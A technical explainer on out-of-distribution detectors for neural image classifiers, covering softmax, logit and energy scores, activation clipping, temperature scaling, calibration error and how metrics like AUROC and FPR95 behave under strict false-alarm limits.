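# Out-of-distribution detectors for neural network classifiers: confidence, calibration and layer-wise Gaussian scores, and how they perform under a strict false-alarm limit

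## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of spotting inputs to a deployed machine-learning model that differ in kind from the data it was trained on. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) dates the term to 2017 and gives the example of a self-driving car that should raise an alert and hand over to a human when an unfamiliar kind of object appears. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list.

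The fixed list is the source of the trouble. For each class on it the network computes a raw score, the logit $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

These probabilities sum to one over the known classes, so none is left for an input outside them. A network trained only on animals therefore labels a photograph of a car as an animal.

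This matters because the winning probability is often high, since the exponential magnifies small differences between logits. With logits of 5, 2 and 1, the top class gets a probability of 94 percent, and raising its logit to 6 increases that to 98 percent. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, describe classifiers as failing silently for this reason. Their network for handwritten digits gave pure random noise an average top probability of 91 percent, compared with 86 percent for the real digits it misclassified.

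### In and out of distribution

An in-distribution (ID) input, or normal input, comes from the same distribution as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of some forty detection methods. By their definition, a distribution is OOD if, however strictly we define "nearly all" and "almost none", some region contains nearly all of it and almost none of the ID distribution. These distributions cover images together with their labels, so in practice an image is OOD if its true class is missing from the classifier's list of classes. A blurred photo of a dog is still a normal input for a classifier that has a class for dogs.

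Benchmarks use one labelled dataset as ID and others, with different classes, as OOD. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and CIFAR-100 has 100, and the two share no classes. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, and TinyImageNet is a low-resolution subset with 200 of those classes. SVHN contains images of digits from house numbers, and LSUN contains images of scenes.

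Near-OOD inputs resemble the known classes, and far-OOD inputs do not. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has a class for trucks, the pickup trucks of CIFAR-100 are near and the digits of SVHN are far. Test images borrowed from another dataset can show the known classes, so Zhang and colleagues had to remove 1,203 TinyImageNet images whose content overlapped with CIFAR. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that they could not separate near from far by content, so they used how badly existing detectors did on each dataset. Detectors therefore do worse on ImageNet's near-OOD datasets by construction.

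Most of these detectors are post-hoc, which means they work on a trained network without changing its weights. In *OpenOOD*, the first version of the same benchmark, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe this as the detectors' main practical advantage, because training is expensive. A post-hoc detector can use the softmax output, the logits, or the activations of an earlier layer, usually the last one before the logits (the penultimate features). The main families use the classifier's confidence, its confidence after recalibration or a small change to the input, or the distance between an input's features and Gaussian models of the known classes.

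OOD detection is easy to confuse with misclassification detection, the task of finding wrong answers on normal inputs. Suppose a classifier with classes for cats and dogs labels a cat as a dog. A misclassification detector should flag that picture, but if an OOD detector flags it, that counts as a false alarm. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that one score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), worked for both tasks, which has probably added to the confusion. The published metrics add to it too. *Average of Pruning* (2023) reports the same two measures under the same names for each task, and only the make-up of the negative class changes.

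OOD detection and withholding doubtful answers have different ideal scores, though, as Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. For OOD detection, the best possible score is the likelihood ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, which measures how much more common an input is outside the training distribution than inside it and does not involve the labels. For withholding doubtful answers, the best score is the classifier's expected loss on that input. An ambiguous but ordinary photograph has a high expected loss and a low likelihood ratio, so a detector built on confidence will raise some false alarms on normal images that are hard to classify. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 500 of 10,000 test images. If its confidence on those images is low, flagging them would exceed a limit of 100 false alarms several times over.

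### From score to alarm

Every detector of this kind follows the same route. The image goes through the network, the detector computes a single number $S(x)$ from what it finds there, and it compares that number with a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\text{alarm if } S(x) \ge \lambda, \qquad \text{accept if } S(x) < \lambda$$

After an alarm, the system can discard the label, ask a person, or fall back on a cautious default. Many papers instead define the score as a confidence, so a low score raises the alarm. Changing the sign converts one version into the other.

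Take a classifier with ten known classes and let the anomaly score be one minus the MSP. Here are invented scores for ten normal and ten OOD images, in order:

| Inputs | Anomaly scores |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.27, 0.41, 0.66 |
| OOD | 0.04, 0.07, 0.22, 0.35, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62, 0.71, 0.80, 0.88 |

The OOD scores are higher on the whole, but the two rows overlap, and no threshold separates them. Lowering it gives the following:

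| Threshold | False alarms (of 10 ID) | Detected (of 10 OOD) | Missed (of 10 OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.06 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 7 | 10 | 0 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs flagged, the detection rate is the share of OOD inputs flagged, and the miss rate is the share of OOD inputs let through. The trade-off between false alarms and detections varies considerably with the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.45 adds one false alarm and three detections, while lowering it from 0.20 to 0.10 adds two false alarms and no detections.

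The false-alarm rate depends only on the normal inputs, so an operator can set the threshold from held-out normal data, without any OOD examples, and know roughly how many false alarms to expect in ordinary use. The operator can't estimate the miss rate this way, because it depends on which OOD inputs the detector encounters.

### The ROC curve and AUROC

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. In the example, the curve starts at a detection rate of 30 percent with no false alarms, passes through 60 percent at a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, and reaches 100 percent at a false-alarm rate of 70 percent. A detector that guessed at random would follow the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

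The area under this curve, the AUROC, summarizes it in one number, the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random ID input. Ten inputs of each kind make 100 pairs. From the highest ID score to the lowest, the number of OOD scores above each is 3, 6, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 10, 10 and 10. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 79 pairs, and the AUROC is 79 percent. Random guessing has an expected AUROC of 50 percent. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale, which they call debatable, on which 70 to 80 percent is "fair" and anything above 90 percent is "excellent".

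The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score in the example would leave it at 79, although every threshold would have to change. The lecture slides Introduction to Machine Learning connect the count to the Mann-Whitney U statistic, long used to test whether one group tends to rank above another.

A more serious limitation for anyone who can tolerate few false alarms is that the AUROC averages over all false-alarm rates, including ones nobody would accept. If the highest ID score rises from 0.66 to 0.89, so that one normal image scores higher than every OOD image, the AUROC falls only from 79 to 76, but the detection rate without false alarms falls from 30 percent to zero.

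Real detectors show the same gap. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, took a CIFAR-10 network with ODIN, a detector that rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the image, and fixed the threshold so that 5 percent of CIFAR-10 test images raised an alarm. They then left it alone and changed the OOD data:

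| OOD dataset | AUROC | Missed at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 99.1% | 4.3% |
| LSUN | 97.9% | 11.4% |
| SVHN | 89.9% | 50.9% |

An AUROC of 90 sounds respectable. Here it went with missing half of the OOD images.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object to the practice of choosing a separate threshold for each OOD test set. When the threshold is set to make the two error rates equal on SVHN, the same detector has a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of 18.5 percent each. Nobody can set the threshold this way in deployment, because it requires knowing in advance which kind of unfamiliar input will arrive.

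### Which inputs count as positive

Besides the AUROC, most papers report FPR95, the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95 percent, but the term has two incompatible meanings.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced ODIN, treats ID inputs as positive, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts. FPR95 in that paper is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95 percent of ID inputs. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the threshold catches 95 percent of OOD inputs.

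Similar FPR95 values can measure different errors. For the plain MSP score on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues report a miss rate of 34.7 percent against TinyImageNet, while Hendrycks and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 34.9 percent averaged over several OOD datasets. Both papers call the figure FPR95.

Papers differ on whether ID or OOD inputs count as positive. OpenOOD counted ID inputs as positive in its 2022 version and OOD inputs in version 1.5. Zhang and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper as precedent for treating OOD as positive, while Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list the same paper among those that treat ID as positive. Both readings have some support, because Hendrycks and Gimpel computed one of their metrics, the area under the precision-recall curve, both ways. They did not report FPR95. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues add that some papers leave their convention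 unstated.

| Printed in a paper | If ID is positive | If OOD is positive |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 100% minus the false-alarm rate | Detection rate |
| False-positive rate | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
| FPR95 | Miss rate at 5% false alarms | False-alarm rate at 5% misses |
| FPR99 | Miss rate at 1% false alarms | False-alarm rate at 1% misses |
| AUROC | Same value | Same value |

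Swapping the positive class does not change the AUROC, because reversing both the labels and the sign of the score keeps every correctly ranked pair correctly ranked. It does change the FPR95. The two versions of FPR95 are different points on the ROC curve, so converting one into the other requires the curve itself. In the small example, which uses 90 percent instead of 95, accepting nine of the ten ID inputs also accepts four OOD inputs, an FPR90 of 40 percent with ID as the positive class. Catching nine of the ten OOD inputs also flags six ID inputs, an FPR90 of 60 percent with OOD as the positive class.

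The ID-positive version is the useful one for a strict false-alarm limit, because its threshold is set from normal data alone and does not change when the OOD data change. In an ID-positive paper, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent is a true-positive rate of 99 percent, and FPR99 is the miss rate at that threshold. From here on, FPR95 and FPR99 have this ID-positive meaning, while "false-positive rate" by itself means the false-alarm rate.

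Ten normal images are too few to set a threshold for a strict false-alarm limit, because one false alarm among them is already a rate of 10 percent. The 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are enough to set it roughly. At a 1 percent limit, the 100 images that the detector scores as most unusual would raise an alarm.

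## Confidence scores taken from the classifier's output

The simplest detectors compute a single score from the logits alone. The three standard scores are the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the maximum logit and the energy. Switching from one score to another can reverse which of two inputs appears more likely to be out-of-distribution.

### Three scores from the same logits

Let $m$ be the class with the largest logit. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{z_m}$ gives

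$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_i p_i = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq m} e^{-(z_m-z_j)}}$$

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends only on the gaps between the top logit and the others, so adding 100 to every logit leaves it unchanged. The maximum logit, $z_m$, does reflect the overall level of the logits, but it uses only the winning class's logit.

The energy uses all the logits:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{z_i/T}$$

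The name comes from physics, where probable states have low energy. Normal inputs should therefore have low energy, and papers usually report $-E$, which is high for them. With the temperature $T$ at its usual value of 1,

$$-E(x) = z_m + \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq m} e^{-(z_m-z_j)}\Big)$$

So $-E$ is the maximum logit plus a term that grows as the other logits get closer to the maximum. This term is at most the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. It equals minus the logarithm of the MSP. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) used this identity in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* to argue that the softmax discards useful information.

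Take a network with three classes and two inputs, A and B:

| Score (higher looks more normal) | A: logits (10, 8, 0) | B: logits (4, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Maximum logit | 10 | 4 |
| $-E$ | 10.13 | 4.04 |

A is the more suspicious input according to MSP, but B is far more suspicious according to the other two scores. A could be an ordinary photograph that fits two similar classes, such as husky and wolf, while B has only weak evidence for its class and even less for the others. If so, MSP ranks them in the wrong order.

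The opposite can also happen. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives a normal image one logit of 10 and 999 logits of 0, and an OOD image one logit of 9 and 999 logits of 4. The MSP is 96 percent for the normal image and 13 percent for the OOD image, and the maximum logit also ranks the two correctly. But $-E$ ranks them wrongly, at 10.0 for the normal image and 11.0 for the OOD image, because the exponentials of the OOD image's 999 smaller logits add up.

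High runner-up logits therefore make an input look more out-of-distribution under MSP and less so under energy, and they don't affect the maximum logit. The best treatment seems to depend on the network. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), penalising high runner-up logits worked best for a ResNet-50d, rewarding them worked best for a MobileNetV3, and using the top logit alone worked best for a Swin Transformer. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that OOD images tend to have flatter logits, with a lower maximum and higher values elsewhere, which supports MSP's treatment. It proposes a score called LogitGap, the top logit minus the average of the rest. LogitGap is 6 for A and 4 for B, so it ranks that pair as the maximum logit does, but it also gets the 1,000-class example right.

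### The original softmax experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on images, text and speech. For images they trained a small fully connected network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then fed each network inputs from elsewhere and measured how well the top probability separated the two groups. Some of their results:

| Classifier | OOD inputs | AUROC | Mean top probability on OOD inputs |
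|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| MNIST | Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST | Printed letters (notMNIST) | 85% | 92% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | Product reviews | 95% | 62% |
| Topic, 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 75% | 65% |
| Part of speech, newspaper text | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
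| Part of speech, newspaper text | Blogs | 61% | 93% |

The average confidence on printed letters was 92 percent, yet the AUROC was 85. MSP can work as a detector even when it is useless as a probability, because detection only requires normal inputs to score higher than OOD ones. The weak results came from OOD inputs that resembled the training data: blogs, which are closer in style to newspapers than tweets are, and newsgroups on other topics. Hendrycks and Gimpel also measured how far the whole softmax distribution was from uniform, and the results were close to those of MSP.

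The paper describes the ID images in its comparison as all test images in one place and as only the correctly classified ones in another. The proportions it reports suggest the latter, because ID images make up 49 percent of the CIFAR-10 comparison with random noise but only 43 percent of the CIFAR-100 one, and the CIFAR-100 network misclassified 21 percent of its test images. Leaving out misclassified images removes many of the normal inputs that MSP is most likely to flag. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) leaves them out on purpose, so that flagging ordinary errors doesn't count in a score's favor. This is reasonable for comparing scores, but it understates the false alarms to expect in use.

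### Many classes and the maximum logit

In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) argued for using the maximum logit instead of the MSP with large label sets. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes look alike, and a good classifier divides its probability among similar classes when it cannot distinguish them. If five breeds of dog share the top logit, the MSP cannot exceed 20 percent, however strong the evidence that the image shows a dog, but the maximum logit can still be high.

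The comparison of the two scores used ResNet-50 networks and OOD data that had played no part in training or tuning. For the ImageNet network, switching to the maximum logit raised the AUROC from 80 to 87 percent on photographs of textures, from 79 to 83 on the scenes of Places365, and from 75 to 77 on LSUN. For a network trained on the 365 scene classes of Places365, the average AUROC rose from 76.0 to 85.8. On CIFAR-10, which has ten fairly distinct classes, it rose only from 90.08 to 90.22, so earlier work on small datasets had no reason to prefer the maximum logit.

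Much of the gain in the scene classifier's average came from computer-generated blobs, where the AUROC rose from 72 to 98 percent. On Places69, which contains scenes from classes the network was not trained on, it rose only from 61 to 64 percent. The entry for ImageNet against random black-and-white pixels looks like a misprint. It lists an AUROC of 79 percent and an FPR95 of 4 percent for the maximum logit, but an FPR95 that low implies an AUROC of at least 91 percent.

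Later benchmarks also found that most of the maximum logit's gain over MSP came on inputs that look very different from the training data. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 85.2 for MSP and 89.6 for the maximum logit on far-OOD data, but 76.0 and 76.5 on near-OOD data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) compared the two scores on a DenseNet-121. They nearly tied on images of unseen classes, at 77.6 and 77.7, but the maximum logit led by 77.3 to 72.6 on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, which contain corrupted photographs and artistic renditions of classes the network was trained on. Those are normal inputs, so a score that flags them more readily will raise more false alarms.

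The maximum logit also works for multi-label classifiers, where a softmax makes no sense. Such a classifier can find a dog, a sofa and a person in one picture, so its outputs need not sum to a fixed total. Hendrycks and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 90.9 and 90.3 percent with the maximum logit for two such networks, trained on the PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO datasets respectively. Applying a softmax to the MS-COCO network's outputs lowered its AUROC by 19.6 percent.

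### The energy score

Liu and colleagues tested energy on wide residual networks against six OOD datasets. On CIFAR-10, switching from MSP to energy cut the average miss rate at 5 percent false alarms from 51.0 to 33.0 percent. On CIFAR-100 the improvement was smaller, from 80.4 to 73.6 percent. The gains in AUROC were modest, and on two of the CIFAR-10 comparisons the AUROC fell while the miss rate improved:

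| OOD dataset (CIFAR-10 network) | Missed at 5% false alarms, MSP → energy | AUROC, MSP → energy |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN, cropped | 30.8% → 8.3% | 95.7% → 98.4% |
| SVHN | 48.5% → 35.6% | 91.9% → 91.0% |
| Textures | 59.3% → 52.8% | 88.5% → 85.2% |
| Average of six datasets | 51.0% → 33.0% | 90.9% → 91.9% |

For SVHN and Textures, the ROC curves of the two scores must cross, because energy detects more out-of-distribution inputs at a 5 percent false-alarm rate but fewer at some other rate. Which score detects more at 1 percent cannot be determined from these figures.

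The paper illustrates its argument with one CIFAR-10 image and one SVHN image. Their softmax confidences are 1.0 and 0.99, while their $-E$ scores are 11.19 and 7.11. The example is less persuasive than it looks, because softmax confidence also ranks the two images correctly, and a wider gap matters only if other inputs' scores fall between the two.

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer energy, namely that it is aligned with the probability density of the inputs. Training raises the logit of the correct class, this logit dominates the sum, and so the energy of training images goes down. But for an image with correct class $y$ the usual training loss is

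$$-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j} = -z_y - E(x)$$

and adding the same constant to all of that image's logits leaves this loss unchanged while shifting the energy by the full constant. The loss controls the gaps between logits and does not pin down their common level, so two networks with identical probabilities can have quite different energies. Energy may well track density in practice, but the training objective does not guarantee it.

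*TriScore* (2026) raises a related objection. Some classes may have higher logits than others on average, whatever the input, and raw energy mixes this class-level bias with the evidence about the particular image. *TriScore* proposes subtracting each class's average logit, measured on normal data, before computing the energy.

The basic energy score needs no tuning. Liu and colleagues found that raising the temperature above 1 made it worse, whereas ODIN's softmax score benefits from a high temperature. They also proposed a version that fine-tunes the network on a large collection of outlier images. It penalizes normal images with energy above one margin and outliers with energy below another, which separates the energies of the two groups. This cut the average miss rate on CIFAR-10 to 3.3 percent, but the detector is no longer post-hoc and needs outliers for training.

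Energy and the maximum logit have performed fairly well on convolutional networks. In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's comparison of 22 scores, these two scores were the most consistent top performers on near-OOD data for one such network, VGG-13. Softmax-based scores were best at detecting misclassified normal images.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, the most common kind of neural network, become arbitrarily confident as their inputs grow in magnitude. This limits how well any score computed from a softmax can detect out-of-distribution inputs.

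The proof depends on the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no unit in the network switches between the two, each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The switching points divide the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside region $r$ the logits are

$$z(x) = V_r x + a_r$$

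Now take any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that has left one cannot enter it again. Since there are only finitely many, the line eventually stays in one region for good. From then on the gap between the leading class $k$ and any other class $j$ is

$$z_k - z_j = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

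where $v_k$ and $v_j$ are the rows of $V_r$ for the two classes. The leading class is the one with the largest $v \cdot x$, so every gap grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the MSP tends to 1. With two classes and a gap of $0.3\alpha - 1$, for instance, the confidence is 88 percent at $\alpha = 10$, 99.3 percent at 20 and 99.97 percent at 30.

The conditions are mild. The network must be piecewise linear, which allows convolutions, residual connections, max or average pooling, and leaky ReLU. No two classes may have identical rows in the final region, since their logits could then stay tied. The result holds for almost every $x$, and the input must be free to grow without limit. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature doesn't help, because the gaps between them still grow without limit, only more slowly.

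Hein and colleagues conclude that methods working on the classifier's output cannot recognize such inputs. That is right for the softmax but slightly too strong for the maximum logit and $-E$. By the same algebra, the maximum logit is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$ for large $\alpha$. In directions where $v_k \cdot x$ is positive, the maximum logit keeps rising with $\alpha$, and the input looks more and more normal. Where $v_k \cdot x$ is negative, both scores keep falling, and a detector that uses either will eventually flag the input.

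The theorem does not imply that a network will be confident about a photograph of an unfamiliar object. In the theorem, "far" refers to numerical size, not meaning, and an image can't be scaled indefinitely because pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. In their experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95 percent on CIFAR-10's own test images and 80 percent on SVHN digits, which is too high for images of digits but not close to 100 percent.

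To check how far the effect reaches, they looked for the smallest multiplier that raised the network's confidence on random noise to 99.9 percent. The median was 1.5 for an MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, but after their pixels were forced back into the valid range, about 99 percent or more still received a confidence above 95 percent. The mechanism can therefore produce valid images that fool the network, although they look nothing like camera images.

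Some other classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, give low confidence far from the training data. Their outputs depend on the distance to stored training points and fade to zero far from all of them, which leaves every class with nearly the same probability. Hein and colleagues proposed changing how ReLU networks are trained. Half of each batch consists of noise images, and the loss penalizes high confidence on them. The noise images are made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result. A stronger version, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), first searches near each noise image for the variant with the highest confidence and penalizes that one.

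For a network trained on CIFAR-10, ACET reduced the average confidence on SVHN from 80 to 26 percent and raised the AUROC from 85.0 to 98.1, with no loss of accuracy. It did not help against CIFAR-100, whose images resemble CIFAR-10's. The average confidence there stayed at 76 percent, and the AUROC went from 85.6 to 85.2. The theorem also still applies, because the network is still piecewise linear. The median multiplier needed to reach 99.9 percent confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for the network trained on CIFAR-10, but stayed at 9.9 for the one trained on CIFAR-100.

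### Clipping and rescaling the activations

The logits are weighted sums of the penultimate features, so adjusting those features first can also improve a score. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) observed that the average activation of normal images in an ImageNet network is about the same across units, whereas OOD images produce very large values in a few units. These large values can raise the logits and make an unfamiliar image look normal.

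ReAct caps every activation at a limit $c$ before computing the logits:

$$\bar h_i = \min(h_i, c)$$

ReAct caps activations at a limit, usually the 90th percentile of activations on normal data, which was 1.0 in the ImageNet network. Suppose a logit is the sum of four activations. A normal image with activations (0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.8) gets 3.2, and an OOD image with (0.1, 3.0, 0.1, 0.2) gets 3.4. After capping at 1.0, the normal image still gets 3.2, but the OOD image drops to 1.4. Capping helps the energy score because it depends on the level of the logits. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, ReAct reduced the miss rate at 5 percent false alarms from 58.4 to 31.4 percent for energy, and from 67.0 to 58.3 percent for MSP.

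Setting the cap too low raises the miss rate, which was 41.5 percent at the 80th percentile and 74.6 percent at the 65th, where it was worse than with no cap. Capping at the 90th percentile also lowered accuracy from 75.1 to 73.8 percent, though a system can avoid this by using the uncapped features to label the images it accepts.

Sun and colleagues suspect that the large values come from batch normalization, a layer that rescales activations using averages from the training data. Those averages are wrong for OOD images, and when they recomputed the averages on a batch of OOD images, the large values disappeared. This can't be the full explanation, because networks with other kinds of normalization show the same pattern, and ReAct helped those networks too.

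*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) describes activation shaping, or ASH, which works on each image separately and needs no statistics from the training data. ASH sets the smallest activations to zero, often 90 percent of them. The ASH-S variant then multiplies the rest by $e^{s_1/s_2}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sums of the activations before and after this pruning. The multiplier is larger when activity is spread evenly, because pruning then removes more of the total. It is 12.2 if the surviving activations hold 40 percent of the total and 5.3 if they hold 60 percent. If normal images have more even activity than out-of-distribution images, their logits grow more and the energy gap between the two groups widens.

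Most of the benefit on ImageNet came from the rescaling. Pruning alone lowered the miss rate from 58.4 to 50.3 percent, while ASH-S, which also rescales, lowered it to 22.8 percent. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) drops the pruning, multiplies all the activations by the same factor, and reports better results than ASH-S on every dataset and network it tested. This result depends on normal images having more even activations than out-of-distribution images, but *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that this condition fails on several benchmarks. On three of four benchmarks, pruning separated normal from out-of-distribution images better than scaling did over a broad range of percentiles.

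These methods therefore depend more on the particular network than the plain scores do. Zhang and colleagues measured far-OOD AUROCs on ImageNet of 93.7 percent for ReAct and 95.7 for ASH, compared with 85.2 for MSP, but on near-OOD data the three were within about two points of each other. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, ASH fell to 78.5 percent on far-OOD data, compared with 90.7 for MSP, although Djurisic and colleagues had reported 96.6 percent for ASH on CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet and different OOD images. *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) covers other network designs, including the vision transformer ViT-B/16. On that network, ASH-S missed 99.6 percent of OOD images at 5 percent false alarms, and its AUROC was 16 percent, which means it usually ranked an OOD image as more normal than an in-distribution one.

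## Temperature scaling, input perturbation and training for calibrated confidence

When a classifier gives a confidence of 90 percent, it should be right about nine times out of ten, but modern networks are often overconfident. Correcting their confidence helps some detectors pick out unfamiliar inputs, mainly because it changes how images rank against each other, not because it makes the probabilities more accurate. ODIN, a popular detector of this kind, usually works best at a setting that makes the network's confidence meaningless as a probability.

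### Calibration and its error measure

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a classifier as perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence level $p$,

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p$$

Here $\hat Y$ is the predicted class, $Y$ is the true class, and $\hat P$ is the confidence, usually the MSP. If the classifier is calibrated, 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 80 percent should be correct.

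No finite test set can check this at every level. The usual measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the $n$ test predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here is an invented example with 100 test images and three bins:

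| Images in bin | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 10 | 50% | 10 points |
| 30 | 80% | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 50 | 96% | 45 | 90% | 6 points |

The ECE is $0.2 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 6 = 8$ percent. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, so this classifier is overconfident. The result depends somewhat on how the bins are chosen. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the exact ranking of models changed with the ECE variant, although the same families of models tended to do best.

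With 15 bins, Guo and colleagues typically found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4 to 10 percent. On CIFAR-100, the ECE was 16.5 percent for a 110-layer ResNet and 4.9 percent for LeNet, a much smaller and less accurate design from the 1990s. Calibration tended to be worse in networks that were deeper or wider, used batch normalization, or were trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, this late phase lowered the test error from 29 to 27 percent but made calibration worse.

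Some large networks are both highly accurate and well calibrated. *VOLTA* (2026) cites later work that found this in vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, another recent design.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With logits of 5, 2 and 1, the top probability is 94 percent at $T=1$ and 74 percent at $T=2$. All $K$ probabilities approach $1/K$ as $T$ grows, and the top probability approaches 100 percent as $T$ shrinks towards zero.

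To find $T$, an engineer runs the trained network on held-out, labelled normal images and picks the value that minimizes the average of $-\log p_y(T)$, where $y$ is the correct class. The network's weights stay fixed. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that this loss is convex in $1/T$ and has a single minimum as long as the network misclassifies at least one of the images. At the minimum, the average loss equals the average entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is the loss we would expect if those probabilities were correct. If the network makes no mistakes on these images, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, so using too few images can make an overconfident network more overconfident.

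Guo and colleagues found that adjusting this one number cut the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet from 16.5 to 1.3 percent on CIFAR-100 and from 4.6 to 0.8 percent on CIFAR-10. For a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, the ECE fell from 5.5 to 1.9 percent. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method, multiplies the logits by a matrix of fitted weights. With 100 classes, it has about 10,000 parameters to fit on 5,000 images, and it raised the 110-layer ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5 to 25.5 percent.

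Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive number $T$, which keeps them in the same order and so never changes the predicted class. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property, and that raising $T$ increases the entropy of every prediction. Both results concern the classes within a single image, whereas a detector's performance depends on how it ranks different images.

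### Why good calibration does not imply detection

Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. Their ECE is therefore computed without OOD inputs, and a low value does not show whether confidence is calibrated on such inputs.

A classifier can have a low ECE even if its confidence never varies. The classifier in the table above is right on 76 of its 100 images. Suppose another classifier has the same accuracy but gives every input, familiar or not, a confidence of exactly 76 percent. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 50 percent because its confidence can't separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

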